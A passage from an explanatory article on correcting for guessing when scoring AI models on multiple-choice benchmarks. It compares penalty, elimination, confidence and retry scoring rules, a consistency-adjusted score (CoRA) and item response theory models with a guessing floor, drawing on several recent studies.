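The method also affected rankings on parts of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Some small commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up when they had to answer without options. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the changes are useful only as evidence that the format can change a ranking. Answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options, often solving the problem first and then going through the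 list.

The main drawback is that many questions can't be used. Some multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options, and others have several right answers. Filtering these out removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share from science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once, and they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well. The method also doesn't remove luck from questions that have only two possible answers, such as whether a comment is biased.

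### Penalties, confidence and second attempts

Another approach keeps the answer options but changes how the model uses them. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares six alternatives to ordinary accuracy, using 31 models and questions from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC (school science questions).

- With negative marking, the model can leave a blank, and the prompt announces the old exam rule's penalty of 1/(k − 1) for a wrong answer.
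- In elimination, the model crosses out wrong options and scores the share of them it finds, or nothing if it crosses out the right answer.
- A stricter form of elimination gives 1/(k − 1) for each wrong option crossed out and −1 for crossing out the right one.
- With confidence marking, the model adds a confidence level to its answer. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points depending on the level, and a wrong one costs 0, 2 or 6.
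- In point allocation, the model gives every option a probability and receives a Brier score.
- In "answer until correct", the model tries again after each mistake and scores (r − 1)/(k − 1), where r is the number of options left when it finds the right answer.

These rules have very different chance levels. The next table gives, for each rule, the average score of someone who knows nothing but guesses sensibly.

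| Rule | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Negative marking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elimination, crossing out half | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Elimination with penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence marking, lowest level (maximum 3) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Point allocation, equal probabilities (all-options Brier score, lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
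| Answer until correct, unlimited attempts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the two rules that penalize wrong choices give a guesser an average score of zero at every option count. "Answer until correct" gives a guesser the same average at every option count, so one constant would correct a whole mixed benchmark, but only if attempts are unlimited. If credit stops after two attempts, a guesser averages 0.50 on two-option questions and 0.19 on ten-option questions. Under simple elimination, a guesser scores almost three times as much on ten-option questions as under ordinary accuracy.

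Negative marking and confidence marking ranked the models much as accuracy did. This is expected for negative marking, because nearly all the questions within each dataset have the same number of options, so the penalty matters only when models leave questions blank. The result therefore can't show how negative marking would rank models on a mixed benchmark. The two elimination rules, point allocation and "answer until correct" changed the ranking more than rewording the ordinary prompt did.

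"Answer until correct" was often the best predictor of which models people prefer on LLM Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Its advantage over accuracy was larger for mathematical and expert questions than for creative writing. The likely reason is that users value models that respond well to being corrected, which is a separate ability from knowing the answer at once. That makes the rule a good choice for predicting popularity, but it has little to do with removing luck. The rule was also the most expensive of the six because it takes several turns per question.

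Announcing a penalty also makes the score depend on how readily a model risks a wrong answer. According to *Check The Scoreboard*, GPT-5 models rarely left questions blank, while Command-R+, an older open-weight model, often did. Requiring every model to answer and applying the penalty afterwards avoids this problem.

### Consistency as a discount

Cavalin and colleagues, who tested models on many altered versions of each question, combine accuracy and consistency in a score called CoRA. If A is the raw accuracy on the original questions and S is the share of questions that the model gets right in every version, the score is

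CoRA = A × (1 − (A − S))

On medical exam questions, this lowers GPT-4o's score from 85% to about 75%. MedLlama3's falls from 74% to about 32% because its S is only 18%. BioMedical Llama3, another small medical model, is one point behind MedLlama3 on raw accuracy but ten points ahead on CoRA because it is more consistent.

CoRA still needs a chance level. A model that guesses afresh on every version has an S close to zero, so its CoRA is about (1/k)(1 − 1/k). That is 25% with two options, 19% with four and 9% with ten.

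A higher raw accuracy can also lower CoRA. With S fixed at 18%, CoRA peaks at 35% when A is 59%. MedLlama3 would therefore have scored higher if it had got 15% fewer of the original questions right, without being any more consistent. Reporting A and S separately avoids this problem.

Even S is hard to compare between questions with different numbers of options. The method makes 2 + 6(k − 1) versions of a question with k options, which is 8 versions for two options and 56 for ten. If a model has an independent 99% chance of getting each version right, it passes 92% of the two-option questions but only 57% of the ten-option ones. S therefore favours questions with fewer options, as raw accuracy does. Using the same number of versions for every question would fix this and limit the computation needed.

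### Estimating the guessing floor

Item response theory, a branch of educational testing, predicts each answer from the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the question. Its three-parameter model gives the probability of a right answer as

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(s − b)))

Here, s is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The discrimination, a, controls how steeply the probability of success rises with ability near that difficulty. The floor, c, is the probability of success for a test-taker with very little ability. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) credits Birnbaum (1968) with adding this floor.

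The simpler Rasch model has no floor and the same discrimination for every question, so P is 50% when ability equals difficulty. With c at 25%, the three-parameter model gives 62.5% at that point. Ormerod (2026), in *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, notes that models without a floor have the weakness of predicting almost no right answers from the least able test-takers. That prediction is reasonable for free answers. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, use a Rasch-type model for the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and for Toolathlon, a benchmark for AI agents. Guessing should add very little to scores on either.

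The Rasch model doesn't solve the problem of mixed option counts, because when all AI models answer the same questions, its ability estimates rank them in the same order as raw accuracy does.

If we write t for 1/(1 + exp(−a(s − b))), the three-parameter model becomes P = t + (1 − t)c. When c = 1/k, this is the know-or-guess formula, except that t varies with the difficulty of each question.

An evaluator can estimate c from the results instead of assuming 1/k, which could in principle capture hints in the options as well as plain guessing. But only test-takers far below a question's difficulty provide much information about its floor. Compare a question with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25 to one with a = 0.93, b = −0.52 and no floor:

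| Ability | With floor of 25% | Without floor |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| −2 | 33.9% | 20.1% |
| 0 | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| 1 | 79.8% | 80.4% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 91.2% |

For test-takers with an ability of zero or more, the two curves are less than a point apart. If a benchmark has few results from weak models, the data can't show whether a question has a floor or is slightly easier and has none.

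In the largest recent application, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimates all three parameters for five benchmarks, using results from more than 3,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Even with this many models, it leaves out the weakest because their results made the estimates unstable. One of the benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of mathematics problems with free-form answers, so its floors can't represent guesses among options. Li and colleagues define c more broadly, as the probability that weaker models are right for unintended reasons. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also estimates a floor for each question, on a multilingual version of MMLU and on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems.

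Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used up to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Adding a floor improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters on only one benchmark, HarmBench, and only by the more lenient of two criteria. They suspect that HarmBench's judge sometimes passed responses it should have failed. We can learn little about multiple-choice tests from this result, because models answered all eight benchmarks in free text, where one would expect a floor near zero. Some of the more complex fits failed outright, which shows how difficult it is to estimate so many parameters from so few models.

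Fixing c in advance avoids the problem of estimating it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) set c to 1/k for 19 BBH tasks with 2 to 19 options, using results from 4,395 models. It applied the formula to each task's average score, which requires treating all questions in a task as equally difficult.

This approach requires accurate option counts. Kearns combines three versions of the logical deduction task and lists it as having seven options. If the versions have three, five and seven options, one for each object in the puzzle, the chance level is 22.5% instead of 14.3%. Part of his analysis uses the logarithm of (A − c)/(1 − A), where A is the raw accuracy and c is the chance level, which is undefined for a model at or below chance. An evaluator would have to leave such scores out or adjust them, much as the Open LLM Leaderboard did by clipping.

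A compromise is to set one floor for each type of question. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) describes this for a vocabulary test taken by people, with one floor for real words and another for invented ones. A mixed benchmark could have one floor for each number of options k, either set at 1/k or estimated from many questions together.

With c set to 1/k, the three-parameter model still corrects for chance, but it gives each right answer a weight that depends on how likely it was to be a lucky guess. If an AI model has a 10% chance of knowing the answer, a right answer on a ten-option question counts 2.9 times as much towards its estimated ability as one on a two-option question with the same discrimination. At a 90% chance, the two count almost equally. The same weights also make an average of corrected scores most precise.

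The extra precision depends on a single ability explaining the results on every question. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor accounted for only 47% of the variation between models across their eight safety benchmarks, while three factors accounted for 77%. If a benchmark's two-option questions test one ability and its ten-option questions test another, a weak model's estimated ability will mostly reflect the ability tested by the ten-option questions.
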